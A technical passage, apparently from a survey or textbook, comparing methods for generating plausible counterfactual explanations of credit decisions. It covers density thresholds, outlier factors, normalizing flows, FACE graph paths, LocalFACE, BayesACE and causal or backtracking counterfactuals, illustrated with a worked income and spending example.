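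The population in the income example is a single cloud, so a density threshold is simply a limit on $D^2$, the squared Mahalanobis distance from the centre. Because $e^{-5.99/2}$ is 0.05, the central 95% of people have a $D^2$ of at most 5.99. The applicant at (−1, −1) still needs an income of 0.5, and the lowest spending $s$ that the threshold then allows satisfies

$$\frac{0.25-0.9\,s+s^2}{0.19}=5.99$$

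This gives $s\approx-0.59$, so the counterfactual is (0.5, −0.59), and the applicant's spending rises by 0.41.

The alternative is to drop the threshold and measure the change itself in Mahalanobis units. Raising income alone is now expensive, because it cuts across the narrow band of real cases. If spending rises by $t$ while income rises by 1.5, the squared distance is

$$\frac{1.5^2-1.8\cdot1.5\,t+t^2}{0.19}$$

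This is smallest at $t=1.35$, so the counterfactual is (0.5, 0.35), the same point that the ideal normalizing flow reached.

| Rule | Counterfactual | Rise in spending |
|---|---|---|
| No demand for realism | (0.5, −1) | 0 |
| Central 99% of people | (0.5, −0.85) | 0.15 |
| Central 95% of people | (0.5, −0.59) | 0.41 |
| At least the median density of approved applicants | (0.5, −0.12) | 0.88 |
| Mahalanobis distance, no threshold | (0.5, 0.35) | 1.35 |
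| Central 10% of people | none | – |

The last row is empty because nobody with an income of 0.5 or more is among the central 10%.

The classifier is the same in every row and ignores spending, so the advice about spending comes entirely from the threshold or the metric. The way the lender decides gives no reason to prefer 0.41 to 0.88. A lender that tells the applicant to spend more should at least say that this part of the advice is based on other customers.

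The two approaches can also differ on who needs to change their spending. Another applicant, at (−1, 0.5), earns little and spends a lot. The 95% threshold returns (0.5, 0.5), with no change in spending, because the higher income is enough to make this person's profile ordinary. The Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual the change is, so it can leave an unusual person unusual. Here it again adds 1.35 to spending and returns (0.5, 1.85), and only about one person in 200 lies as far out.

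### What each estimator counts as unusual

A kernel density estimator puts a small hill on every real case and adds up the hills. A point is unusual if few cases lie within a hill's width of it, so which points count as unusual depends heavily on the chosen width. Very narrow hills make the estimated density drop to nearly zero in every gap between cases, and very wide ones can hide the gap between two separate groups.

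The local outlier factor compares a point with its neighbours instead of with the whole population. Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues, in *LOF*, introduced it to describe being an outlier as a matter of degree. For the $k$ nearest neighbours $N_k(x)$ it is

$$\mathrm{LOF}_k(x)=\frac{1}{|N_k(x)|}\sum_{z\in N_k(x)}\frac{\mathrm{lrd}(z)}{\mathrm{lrd}(x)}$$

where lrd, the local reachability density, is roughly one divided by the average distance to the nearest neighbours. A value near 1 means that the point is about as crowded as its surroundings.

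For example, suppose salaried employees lie about 0.01 apart in the data and a small group of self-employed people lie about 1 apart. A point 0.1 from the employees has a factor of about 10 and counts as an outlier. A point 1 from the self-employed has a factor of about 1 and counts as normal, although the data are much sparser there. A density threshold would accept the first point and reject the second, and it could exclude the whole self-employed group.

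*DACE* (Kanamori, Takagi and colleagues, 2020) combines the local outlier factor and the Mahalanobis distance in one objective that penalises both unusual changes and unusual results. It minimises this objective with mixed-integer linear optimisation, which handles problems that combine linear formulas with yes-or-no choices.

The local outlier factor can also serve as a threshold. In *ACE*, Guerrero and Rojas (2025) discard any candidate whose factor is 1.5 or more. (The software they use reports the factor with a minus sign, so their threshold appears as −1.5 and higher scores are better.) Their method is for lenders who pay for each query to someone else's classifier. It fits a statistical model to the classifier's answers so far and uses that model to choose the next query. The method averaged 54 to 78 queries per explanation, depending on the test, while the three rival methods usually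 needed hundreds or thousands.

However, some of its counterfactuals apparently broke the rule. Guerrero and Rojas report a plausibility score that must lie between 0.61 and 1 if the outlier factor stays under 1.5. On a blood donation dataset, the score averaged 0.85 with a standard deviation of 0.32, which is too large for scores confined to that range. The likely reason is the final step, which picks the nearest point on the estimated decision boundary and, as they describe it, doesn't check the outlier factor again.

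In *Counterfactual Explanations Using Optimization With Constraint Learning*, Maragno, Röber and Birbil (2022) use a simpler region, the convex hull of the desired class. This is the smallest convex region that contains all the real cases in that class, like a rubber band stretched around points on a sheet of paper. If the hull is too strict, they widen it by a small margin. In a demonstration on German credit data, one earlier counterfactual changed only the applicant's age. Adding the hull produced more sensible combinations that changed more features.

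A convex hull treats only points outside its boundary as unusual. A point halfway between the well-paid employees and the retired savers lies inside it even if no customer is similar to that point, and a single outlier can stretch the hull a long way. Maragno and colleagues suggest clustering the cases and using one hull per cluster, which would exclude the empty space between the groups but would not stop an outlier from stretching a hull.

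### PPCEF: density from a normalizing flow

Gaussian clouds fit some data badly, and the lender must decide how many to use. In 2024, Wielopolski, Furman and colleagues, in *Probabilistically Plausible Counterfactual Explanations with Normalizing Flows*, proposed PPCEF, which estimates the density with a flow. It searches over the original features and uses the flow only to judge the candidates. If $z$ is the code of a profile $x$, and the flow turns $z$ into $x$ through the steps $f_1,\dots,f_K$, then

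$$\log p(x\mid y)=\log p(z)-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\left|\det\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial z_{k-1}}\right|$$

The sum measures how much the steps stretch the space around the point, since stretching spreads the same number of people more thinly.

PPCEF replaces the requirements for validity and density with penalties:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\; d(x,x')+\lambda\bigl(\ell_v+\ell_p\bigr)$$

$$\ell_v=\max\bigl(0.5+\varepsilon-p_d(y^+\mid x'),\,0\bigr),\qquad \ell_p=\max\bigl(\delta-p(x'\mid y^+),\,0\bigr)$$

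Here $p_d$ is the classifier's probability for the desired class, $\varepsilon$ is a small margin, and $\delta$ is again based on the median density. Each penalty falls to zero once the candidate meets its requirement, so only the distance matters once all the requirements are met. A density penalty that kept falling as density rose would keep pulling the applicant in the income example towards (0.5, 0.45), the most typical approved point.

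When Wielopolski and colleagues replaced $\ell_v$ with cross-entropy, a common loss that keeps rewarding confidence, the average total change on the HELOC credit data rose from 0.85 to 1.91. The weight $\lambda$ has to be large for the penalties to act as constraints. On two small datasets, a weight of 1 produced valid counterfactuals only 46% and 48% of the time, while a weight of 100 always produced them.

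The experiments compared PPCEF with five other methods on seven numerical datasets. With logistic regression as the classifier, at least 99% of PPCEF's counterfactuals passed the density threshold on every dataset. For Artelt and Hammer's method, the pass rate was 40% on law school data and 4% on digits, and the method found no counterfactuals on HELOC. PPCEF processed the whole HELOC test set in 12 seconds, compared with 1,600 seconds for the Wachter search and 9,655 for the prototype method, largely because it handles many applicants at once. With a neural network as the classifier, 92% of PPCEF's HELOC counterfactuals were valid, compared with 81% for the Wachter search.

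The plausibility comparison is not entirely fair, because the test apparently used PPCEF's own density estimate, while Artelt and Hammer's method aims for a threshold under a different one. A perfect score isn't clearly ideal either, because half of real cases lie below the median density by definition. A method that copies values from real cases scored 49% on the law data and 54% on HELOC, about what real people would score. If "plausible" means "could pass for a random draw", as in the formal definition, a method that only produces cases from the denser half makes them too typical.

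The outlier scores are more independent evidence because they don't use the flow. PPCEF's average local outlier factor was between 1.01 and 1.12 on five of the seven datasets, which is close to ideal. On HELOC and another dataset, it was in the tens of millions, as it was for most of the methods, probably because many records are identical, so the distances between neighbours are almost zero and the ratio becomes very large.

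### CountARFactuals: density for mixed data

PPCEF was tested only on numerical features, but loan applications also contain categories such as occupation. *COUNTARFACTUALS* (Dandl, Blesch and colleagues, 2024) uses adversarial random forests, which handle both. Training begins with crude artificial records that ignore the relationships between features, and a random forest learns to tell them from real ones. The program then draws better artificial records from the forest's leaves, the small groups into which its trees sort the cases, and trains a new forest to tell these from the real records. It repeats this until the forest can no longer tell them apart.

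By then the features are roughly independent within each leaf, so the density is easy to calculate:

$$\hat p(x)=\sum_{l:\,x\in X_l}\pi_l\prod_{j}\hat p_{l,j}(x_j)$$

The sum covers the leaves that contain $x$. $\pi_l$ is the share of real cases in leaf $l$, and each $\hat p_{l,j}$ describes one feature within that leaf. For an occupation, $\hat p_{l,j}$ is the proportion of cases in the leaf with that occupation. A profile is unusual if it falls in a sparsely filled leaf or has values that are rare in that leaf. In the income example, the leaves would cover the diagonal band with small rectangles. If the rectangles were too large, combinations such as high income and low spending would look more common than they are.

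Dandl and colleagues offer two ways to use the forest:

- **As a score in a genetic search.** The search repeatedly mixes and alters its best candidates, and the forest supplies realistic alterations.
- **As a generator.** The program picks the features that most affect this person's prediction, keeps the others fixed, and draws new values from the forest for the desired outcome. It trains the forest on the classifier's predictions instead of the true outcomes.

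Both return every valid candidate unless another is at least as good on distance, number of changes and plausibility, and better on at least one of them. In the income example, the ideal set would contain every point from (0.5, −1) to (0.5, 0.45), since more spending makes the profile more typical but moves it further from the original. The lender doesn't have to set a threshold, but the applicant has to choose from the list.

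In one example, the method explains why a classifier rated a batch of Taiwanese coffee as poor. One counterfactual moves the farm to Colombia and changes the bean variety from Typica to Caturra, the most common variety there in the data. Another changes only the altitude, from 800 to 953 metres.

Dandl and colleagues used six artificial datasets, so they knew the true density and could check the scores against it. The forest's density had a median rank correlation of 0.84 with the true density. An older measure, the distance to the nearest real case, had a correlation of 0.69, partly because a point can lie close to one real case in an otherwise empty region. Both forest methods produced more plausible counterfactuals on average than three competing methods. Comparison with the true density is stronger evidence than a score from another estimator, although the datasets had at most 20 features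 and real data may be messier.

### The densest point can be one that nobody occupies

When there are many features, a point with high density can be atypical. If 100 independent features each follow a standard normal distribution, the density is highest at the centre, where somebody is exactly average in every respect. But each feature adds 1 on average to the squared distance from the centre, so people lie about $\sqrt{100}=10$ units away, and 95% of them lie between 8.6 and 11.4. The density at the centre is about $e^{50}$ times the density at distance 10, but practically nobody is near the centre because the volume around it is tiny compared with the volume further out.

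A density threshold accepts the centre, but in practice this does little harm to the closest-point search, which stops as soon as it reaches the threshold. With the median density as the threshold, a search that starts further out stops about 9.97 units from the centre, where real people are common. The problem is greater for a method that looks for the most probable point, as PAR does, and for any penalty that still applies however high the density gets.

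The same geometry helps explain a known failure of deep generative models. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained such models, including flows, on small photographs of animals and vehicles. The models gave higher densities to photographs of house numbers, which were not in the training data. The house numbers had a similar average to the training images but varied less. In the example with 100 features, people whose features varied half as much as usual would lie about 5 units from the centre, where the density is about $e^{37.5}$ times that of a typical person.

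One later remedy is to reject points whose density is unusually high as well as those whose density is unusually low. Another is to divide the density by that of a second model trained to capture only the background. PPCEF uses neither. Its good outlier scores suggest the problem was mild on most of its datasets, but a lender using a flow should check outlier scores too.

### Density depends on the units

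Density is the number of people per unit of space, so it depends on the units. Measuring income in thousands of pounds instead of pounds multiplies every density by 1,000. A threshold fixed as a number would then be wrong, while one set at the median density would adjust automatically. The Mahalanobis distance doesn't change. The local outlier factor can change if only one feature is rescaled, because the nearest neighbours may change.

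Taking logarithms, a common way to prepare income data, causes a bigger problem because it changes which points are densest. Suppose the median income is £30,000 and the logarithm of income follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. The densest income is £30,000 on the logarithmic scale but about £23,400 in pounds. The densest region containing 95% of people runs from about £11,300 to £79,900 on the logarithmic scale, and from about £7,800 to £69,500 in pounds. A counterfactual income of £75,000 therefore counts as plausible only if the analyst stored the column as logarithms, even though the people and the classifier are the same.

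A ratio of two densities avoids the problem because a change of units multiplies both by the same factor. But the density of approved applicants divided by the density of all applicants is just the approval rate at that point divided by the overall approval rate. In the income example, this ratio is the same for every approved point, including (0.5, −1), so it can't be used to distinguish ordinary profiles from rare ones.

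## FACE and paths through dense regions

Unlike a density threshold, FACE, the method of Poyiadzi and colleagues, takes the route to a counterfactual into account as well as the destination.

Poyiadzi and colleagues illustrate this with a refused case and four possible counterfactuals. Point A is the closest counterfactual and lies in a nearly empty region. Point B gets a more confident approval, but few real cases lie near it either. C and D both lie among many real cases and well inside the approved region. C is closer, so a search for the closest point above a density threshold would return C rather than D. They choose D because an unbroken band of real cases connects the refused case to D but not to C.

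For example, the lender that approves well-paid employees and retired savers might refuse an employee whose features are closer to a retired saver's than to any approved employee's. But if the data contain almost nobody partway between a working employee and a retired saver, FACE will favour an approved employee, provided that a chain of employees, each paid slightly more than the last, connects the refused employee to the approved one.

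A FACE path starts at the refused applicant and has to cross the decision boundary, whereas the path behind a justified counterfactual stays on the approved side and may pass through regions without data. A FACE path is made up of other people's records, so its existence doesn't show that one person could follow it.

### Measuring a path by density

FACE measures a path $\gamma$ by adding up its length, with each small piece weighted according to how sparse the data are there:

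$$\mathcal D_{f,\gamma}=\int_\gamma f\bigl(p(\gamma(t))\bigr)\,|\gamma'(t)|\,dt$$

Here $p$ is the density, $|\gamma'(t)|\,dt$ is the length of a tiny step, and $f$ is a function that falls as density rises. Poyiadzi and colleagues use $f(p)=-\log p$ in their experiments. A short path through an empty region can therefore have a greater weighted length than a long one through a crowded region.

In the income example, the straight path from the applicant at (−1, −1) to the closest counterfactual at (0.5, −1) has length 1.5 and cost 4.67. The diagonal path to (0.5, 0.5) is longer, at 2.12, but its cost is only 2.42. The lowest-cost straight path to an approved point ends at about (0.5, 0.28) and has a cost of 2.33, half that of the path to the closest counterfactual.

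Finding the best path among all possible curves is hard, so FACE only considers paths that go from one training case to another in straight steps. It estimates the density at the midpoint of each step and uses that value for the whole step. The weight of the step, or edge, between cases $x_i$ and $x_j$ is

$$w_{ij}=f\!\left(\hat p\Bigl(\frac{x_i+x_j}{2}\Bigr)\right)\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert$$

where $\hat p$ is the estimated density. The approximation works well for short edges. A long edge can mislead, because its midpoint may happen to fall in a small crowd with empty space on both sides.

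### The algorithm

The method has five steps:

1. Treat every training case, including the applicant, as a point in a graph.
2. Join two cases with an edge if they are at most a distance $\varepsilon$ apart and the change from one to the other is allowed.
3. Give each edge the weight above.
4. Mark as a target every case for which the classifier's confidence in the desired outcome is at least $t_p$ and the density is at least $t_d$.
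5. Find the cheapest path from the applicant to any target.

The lender decides which changes are allowed. For example, it can rule out any edge that changes a person's sex and let age change in only one direction. (The age rule needs directed edges, but the published algorithm uses undirected ones.) An applicant can then add personal limits. If they don't want to get divorced, the lender can take the stored graph and remove the edges that involve a divorce. If they say that changing jobs would be twice as hard as changing marital status, the edge weights change and the lender has to build a new graph.

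The second step of the published pseudocode contains an error. It omits an edge when the distance exceeds $\varepsilon$ *and* the change is allowed, so it keeps every forbidden change, however large. The accompanying text makes clear that the step should omit an edge if the distance exceeds $\varepsilon$ *or* the change is forbidden.

The last step uses Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard way of finding shortest paths. Suppose an applicant S can reach an approved case T directly or through two other cases, U and V:

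| Edge | Length | Density at midpoint | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| S to T | 2 | 0.02 | 7.82 |
| S to U | 1 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| U to V | 1 | 0.4 | 0.92 |
| V to T | 1 | 0.5 | 0.69 |

The algorithm starts at S and records a path weight of 0.69 to U and 7.82 to T. It always processes the remaining case with the lowest total weight next, so it moves to U and records a total of 1.61 to V. Going through V brings the total to T down from 7.82 to 2.30. The algorithm therefore chooses the route through U and V, although it is 50% longer than the direct edge. It would choose the direct edge only if the density at that edge's midpoint were above about 0.32.

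### When the logarithm turns negative

Dijkstra's algorithm never reconsiders a case once it has dealt with it, so it is guaranteed to find the shortest path only if no edge has a negative weight. The published algorithm assumes a density between 0 and 1, like a probability, but an ordinary density estimate can be greater than 1, which makes $-\log p$, and therefore the edge weight, negative.

The density in the income example peaks at about 0.37, so no edge there has a negative weight. But many analysts rescale each feature to run from 0 to 1 before training a model. If they map the range from −3 to 3 onto that scale, every density becomes 36 times larger, and about 92% of people are where the density exceeds 1. Edges there have negative weights, so a path could keep reducing its total weight by going back and forth between two neighbours, and no path would have the lowest total weight.

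Dividing every density by the highest one solves this problem, but an edge whose midpoint is at the densest point then has zero weight, whatever its length.

Even when all costs are positive, the choice of units can change the result. Suppose the lender measures both features in units 20 times smaller. Every edge in the small graph becomes 20 times longer and every density 400 times smaller. The direct edge now costs about 396 and the detour about 406, so FACE chooses the direct edge. FACE allows any positive weight function, so a lender could avoid both problems by using $1/p$ instead of $-\log p$. $1/p$ is never negative, and rescaling all the features by the same factor multiplies every path's cost equally.

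### Three ways to build the graph

Poyiadzi and colleagues describe three versions of the graph. They differ in which cases they join and how they judge density.

| Graph | Which cases it joins | How it judges density |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel | Cases at most $\varepsilon$ apart | A kernel density estimate at the midpoint |
| k-nearest-neighbour | Each case and its $k$ nearest neighbours | The distance between the two cases |
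| Epsilon | Cases at most $\varepsilon$ apart | The distance between the two cases |

The kernel graph requires a separate density estimate and a choice of kernel width, but the estimate can show that a fairly long edge crosses a dense area. The other two graphs use edge length in place of the estimate, assuming that cases are close together where data are dense and far apart where data are sparse. They therefore penalise a long edge twice, for its length and for the low density its length implies, even if many other cases lie between its ends.

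The k-nearest-neighbour graph gives everyone some neighbours, including people with unusual profiles, whose edges are longer, but an epsilon graph gives no edges to someone whose nearest neighbour is further away than $\varepsilon$. In their experiments, Poyiadzi and colleagues also put a distance limit on the k-nearest-neighbour graph, which removes this advantage. The epsilon graph can also produce negative edge weights, because its published formula replaces the density with $\varepsilon^d/\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert$, where $d$ is the number of features, and the weight is negative when this term exceeds 1. With two features and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.5, that happens for any edge shorter than 0.25.

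Chou, Moreira and colleagues say in their 2021 survey, *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, that epsilon graphs gave the most feasible counterfactuals in the FACE experiments, but Poyiadzi and colleagues report no such ranking.

### The evidence for FACE

The original experiments are small. Poyiadzi and colleagues trained a neural network on an artificial dataset with two features and plotted the five shortest paths from a refused point to targets with a confidence of at least 0.75. For each type of graph they show three settings, from strict to loose. The strictest produced no counterfactual, the middle one produced what they call a good counterfactual, and the loosest produced what they call a bad one. With the k-nearest-neighbour graph, for instance, the good result came from four neighbours and a distance limit of 0.35, and the bad one from ten neighbours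 and a limit of 0.80.

The FACE paper recommends starting with a strict setting and relaxing it until a counterfactual appears. This worked on a plot where the gaps were visible, but a lender with twenty features can't check by eye whether relaxing the setting has let the path jump across empty regions.

The FACE paper's other experiment started with two images of a handwritten zero and asked for an eight. Each path passed through other zeros before ending at an eight, which the paper describes as a smooth transformation. The paper compares its results on artificial data with the Wachter search by looking at the plots. It reports no numerical scores or user tests, and it leaves to future work whether the suggested changes match changes that really happen.

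An independent test on real data was much less encouraging. In *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation*, De Toni, Viappiani and colleagues (2022) compared FACE with several other methods, including their own, which asks people which changes they would prefer. They used census records, where the desired outcome is a prediction of high income, and the Give Me Some Credit data. With a neural network as the classifier, FACE found a counterfactual for only 15% of people in the census data and 24% in the credit data, while their own method found one for 100% and 89%, respectively.

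For people with scores in the lowest quarter, FACE's success rate was close to zero on the census data and 20% on the credit data. De Toni and colleagues say FACE fails because it needs a feasible path to a similar person with a favourable outcome. People with very low scores are presumably further from any such person, so their paths need more links and are more likely to break.

The set-up probably made the results worse. To save memory, De Toni and colleagues built the graph from a random tenth of the data, which widens the gaps between neighbours. They also set the distance limit to 1. Occupation is encoded as a list of 0s and 1s, and changing it alters two entries, which moves the record by about 1.41. If the limit applied to these lists, no step could have changed someone's occupation. This problem with categories can't explain the failures on the credit data, which have none. The classifier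 also mattered. With a decision tree, FACE succeeded for 59% of people in the credit data.

### The limits of searching among real cases

When FACE finds no path, the graph has usually split into separate parts, with the applicant in one and all the targets in others. This can be informative, because it means the data contain no gradual route to approval under the chosen settings. But the applicant still needs an explanation, and the lender can only supply one by loosening the settings. A small $\varepsilon$ excludes people in sparse regions and produces long lists of tiny steps, while a large $\varepsilon$ allows jumps across the gaps the method is supposed to avoid.

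FACE is also limited to profiles that already exist in the data. In the income example, it would pick an approved customer near (0.5, 0.28), whose income might be higher than the applicant needs. The disclosure problem described for nearest neighbours is worse here, because showing the applicant the whole path reveals the record of every customer along it.

Memory becomes a problem with large datasets. A table with an entry for every pair of cases grows with the square of the number of cases, and Valero-Leal, Larrañaga and Bielza (2025), in *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning*, calculate that 100,000 cases would need close to 80 gigabytes. Storing only the edges between neighbours would ease the problem. If each case has 50 neighbours, there are about five million edges, which would take a small fraction of that memory.

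Valero-Leal and colleagues also say that the running time can grow with the cube of the number of cases, because Dijkstra's algorithm may have to run once for every possible target. However, a single run from the applicant finds the shortest path to every reachable case, so the repetition is unnecessary.

### LocalFACE

LocalFACE builds a small graph around each person instead of one graph for everybody. Small, Clark and colleagues designed it partly because FACE needs access to the whole dataset and leaves out people in sparse regions (*Counterfactual Explanations via Locally-guided Sequential Algorithmic Recourse*, 2023). Its three stages are explore, exploit and enhance.

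In the explore stage, the program looks for a counterfactual that the person can probably reach. It finds the $k$ nearest real cases and picks the one that best combines a high classifier score with a short distance. It then moves partway towards that case, adjusting its direction by the average direction of its recent steps, and repeats this process until the score is high enough. Every step has to stay within $\varepsilon$ of a real case, but the new points don't have to be real cases themselves.

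The exploit stage builds a chain of real cases from the person to this counterfactual. At each step it chooses the neighbour with the highest value of

$$\frac{1+\cos\theta}{2}\times\bar p$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the step and the direction of the counterfactual, and $\bar p$ is the average density along the step. A step straight towards the counterfactual gets full credit and a step directly away from it gets none. The program also adds edges between cases further apart on the chain if the space between them is dense enough. A long step is therefore acceptable if enough people lie along it, whereas FACE's distance limit would forbid it.

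The enhance stage runs Dijkstra's algorithm on this small graph. Small and colleagues offer two ways to weight the edges. One uses plain distance and requires every point on an edge to be above a density threshold. The other requires only the average density along the edge to be above the threshold and multiplies the distance by that average. The second formula is incorrect as published, because it gives denser edges larger weights and so favours the sparsest route that passes the threshold.

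LocalFACE was tested on a model that predicts whether a patient is ready to leave intensive care, using records from a hospital in Bristol and a large American database. It found a path for all 2,806 patients in the test set and took 0.45 seconds on average. The three examples discussed in detail used between 1.27% and 5.18% of the training data, or roughly 180 to 720 records. The program still has to search an index of the whole dataset to find each set of neighbours, so the hospital can't discard the other records.

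Small and colleagues found a path for every patient, a clear improvement on FACE's record elsewhere, but they didn't run FACE on the same patients or measure how good the paths were. One example makes medical sense, with the patient's fever coming down and the patient coming off the ventilator. In another, the path takes the patient off the ventilator but puts them back on at the sixth step, where the model's score drops. The researchers point out that going back on a ventilator is common in intensive care, but it is a strange step to include in a plan for getting someone discharged.

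The same path also shortens the time the patient has already spent in intensive care, which is impossible. Small and colleagues suggest that a doctor could still learn from it that the model would have approved the discharge earlier in the stay. They planned to test the method with clinicians but had not yet done so.

### Planning a path without the records

Valero-Leal and colleagues' method, DAACE, removes the graph. It estimates the density from the training data and then searches for a path anywhere in the feature space, with a penalty setting that controls how strongly it avoids sparse regions. Each path consists of a few connected straight lines. A genetic algorithm starts with 100 candidate paths and improves them by moving their corners and end points. The end point must meet the same kinds of confidence and density thresholds as in FACE.

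One version estimates the density with a normalizing flow. Another, BayesACE, uses a Bayesian network, a diagram showing which features depend directly on which others, with a formula for each dependence. An expert can inspect the diagram and object to a connection that makes no sense, which is much harder with a flow. But the type of network BayesACE uses assumes that numerical features have linear relationships with normally distributed errors, so it fits many datasets less well.

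The main test used artificial records drawn from kernel density estimates of 15 real datasets, so the paths could be measured with a known density. The flow version found better paths than FACE, even when FACE used the true density. BayesACE was about as good as FACE with a flow. Its median score was −0.07 against 0.08 (lower is better), but the difference was not statistically significant. BayesACE did better when the penalty for sparse regions was low and worse when it was high, as one would expect from a less accurate density estimate.

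The paths were also surprisingly simple. One corner was usually enough, and at the lowest penalty a straight line was best.

The comparison favours DAACE because the researchers gave FACE only 1,000 of the 15,000 to 50,000 records in each artificial dataset, while DAACE could put its corners anywhere. They also joined every pair of FACE's cases and relied on the edge weights to discourage long jumps. This prevented the graph from splitting, so the experiment doesn't test how either method handles the people for whom FACE usually fails. It does show that a good density estimate can replace a large collection of stored records.

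They also applied BayesACE to environmental data on 3,142 American counties, looking for changes that would improve a county's overall rating by two categories out of seven. Its paths again scored better than FACE's at low penalties and worse at high penalties. For Los Angeles, BayesACE's path lowered the county's sociodemographic index by 1.9, while FACE's raised it by 0.6.

Valero-Leal and colleagues conclude that FACE's proposal may be unrealistic, partly because it had a higher path cost, and they note that FACE also lowered the index at higher penalties. The results could also mean that the advice depends heavily on settings unrelated to Los Angeles. A county official who received only one of these paths could not tell that a different penalty could have reversed part of it.

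## Why a likely profile is not always an achievable one

Poyiadzi and colleagues call FACE's counterfactuals feasible because the path to them runs through crowded regions, but a crowded region shows only that a profile is likely, meaning that many people have it. A profile is achievable if this particular applicant could come to have it. Calling a profile "realistic" can also mean that changing one feature would cause the others to change, as when a pay rise leads someone to spend more. Density estimates provide no direct evidence that a profile is achievable or that these causal effects would occur.

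### Rare profiles that are easy to reach, and common ones that are not

If the applicant in the income example gets a pay rise and keeps spending the same amount, they reach the rare profile (0.5, −1). To reach the ordinary profile (0.5, 0.5), they would also have to spend more.

Density depends on both how many people ever reach a profile and how long they stay there. If everyone spent one month of a 40-year working life with a new salary and their old spending habits, only one person in 480 would have that profile at any given time. A density estimate would rate it as unlikely, even though everyone has it at some point.

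A path can run through common profiles even if nobody has followed it. Suppose a lender refuses a 40-year-old applicant who left school at 16. The lender's data contain many 41-year-olds with a college diploma, 43-year-olds with a bachelor's degree and 45-year-olds with a master's, so a chain of common profiles leads to approval. But all these people may have finished studying by 25 and never gone back, in which case none of them moved along the chain.

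*Preserving Causal Constraints in Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers* gives two similar examples. Advice to get a master's degree without getting any older can lead to a common profile, because other people of the applicant's age may well have that degree. A counterfactual that makes the applicant three years younger can be connected to the original profile by a dense path through people one and two years younger. A lender can forbid such changes only if it already knows about them.

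The paper also tests this on census records, selected so that the low earners were over 35 and the high earners under 45. Counterfactuals that follow the data therefore tend to make people younger. The contrastive explanation method, which uses an autoencoder penalty, satisfied the rules about age only about 40% of the time. This shows that an autoencoder trained on a snapshot of the population doesn't learn that people can't get younger. Methods designed around the age rules did better, as expected.

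### What follows from changing one feature

Predicting how a pay rise would change someone's spending requires a causal model. A structural causal model has a formula for each feature, based on the feature's causes and on background conditions, which are influences from outside the model, such as a person's thrift. An intervention replaces one feature's formula with a fixed value and keeps the other formulas. This changes the features that depend on it but not the features that cause it.

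Kaddour and colleagues use a farmer's sprinkler to explain the difference between intervening and observing. The season affects both the rain and how long the sprinkler runs, so days when it happened to run for ten minutes may also differ from other days in how much it rained. If the farmer sets it to ten minutes, that doesn't change the season or the rain. A density estimate can only describe the days the farmer observed.

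Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, look for the intervention that changes the decision with the least effort, taking into account its effects on other features. In one of their simulations, the second feature is 0.3 times the first plus some random variation, and the classifier approves anyone for whom the first feature plus five times the second reaches $225,000. If we treat the two features as income and savings, an applicant with an income of $80,000 and savings of $24,000 is $25,000 short. If their savings stay fixed, they need $25,000 more income. If savings rise with income, $10,000 more income is enough, because it adds $3,000 to their savings, which the classifier multiplies by five.

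In the demonstrations, actions chosen this way took less effort than actions based on the nearest counterfactual. But the researchers knew the causal structure of the simulation and only had to estimate the formulas. If a lender assumes that income raises savings when the two only share a cause, such as wealthy parents, the extra $10,000 of income adds nothing to the applicant's savings and the lender refuses them again. It would be safer to state the whole target, an income of $90,000 and savings of $27,000, because the classifier approves that profile however the applicant reaches it.

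The income example shows why data alone can't settle the structure. Write $x_1$ for income and $x_2$ for spending. Perhaps income drives spending:

$$x_2=0.9\,x_1+u_2$$

where $u_2$ is the person's own tendency to spend more or less than others on the same income. Or perhaps the cost of living in the person's town, $c$, drives both:

$$x_1=\sqrt{0.9}\,c+u_1,\qquad x_2=\sqrt{0.9}\,c+u_2$$

With suitable spreads for the background conditions, both models produce the same distribution of points. In the first, raising the applicant's income to 0.5 gives (0.5, 0.35), because the applicant still spends 0.1 less than is usual for that income. In the second, a pay rise doesn't change the cost of living, so spending stays at −1 and the result is (0.5, −1).

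*Preserving Causal Constraints in Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers* proposes a distance that needs only part of a causal model. For a feature with known causes, the search compares the new value with the one the formula predicts from the new values of those causes, rather than with the person's original value. This removes whatever was unusual about the person. An applicant at (−1, 0.5) spends 1.4 more than people on that income usually do. If income drives spending, an intervention that raises income to 0.5 preserves the extra 1.4 and gives (0.5, 1.85), while the proposed distance removes it and favours (0.5, 0.45).

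When nobody can write down the formulas, the paper suggests asking people to label counterfactuals as feasible or not and training the generator on those labels. With 100 labels, nearly 80% of the counterfactuals obeyed the rule that age can't fall, although the labels in this test apparently came from a fixed rule rather than from people.

### Changing the past instead of the rules

An on-manifold search uses no causal model, but its results often resemble backtracking, a kind of causal reasoning that *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) formalizes. The paper starts from the dilemma that, if the world follows fixed laws, something could have turned out differently only if a law had failed or the earlier conditions had been different. An intervention overrides a law, while a backtracking counterfactual keeps every law and changes the background conditions,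 preferably as little as possible.

One example is a firing squad. A court orders an execution, the captain signals, two riflemen shoot, and the prisoner dies. Intervention and backtracking give different answers about what would have happened if the first rifleman hadn't shot. Under an intervention, only his action changes, perhaps because his rifle jammed, so the second rifleman still fires and the prisoner still dies. Under backtracking, the riflemen always obey the captain, so the captain can't have signalled, the court can't have ordered the execution, and the prisoner is alive.

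In the income example, suppose backtracking makes the smallest possible change to the background conditions, with each measured in its own standard deviations. If income drives spending, the result is (0.5, 0.35), the same as under an intervention. If the cost of living drives both, most of the extra income comes from imagining that the applicant lives in a more expensive town, where they would also spend more, and the result is again (0.5, 0.35).

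| Reading | Income drives spending | Cost of living drives both |
|---|---|---|
| Change income and hold spending fixed | (0.5, −1) | (0.5, −1) |
| Intervene on income | (0.5, 0.35) | (0.5, −1) |
| Backtrack | (0.5, 0.35) | (0.5, 0.35) |

Backtracking gives the same result here as the Mahalanobis distance and the ideal normalizing flow. The three provably agree whenever every relationship is linear and the background conditions follow independent bell curves. Von Kügelgen and colleagues argue more generally that backtracking stays closer to the data manifold because it leaves the causal laws intact.

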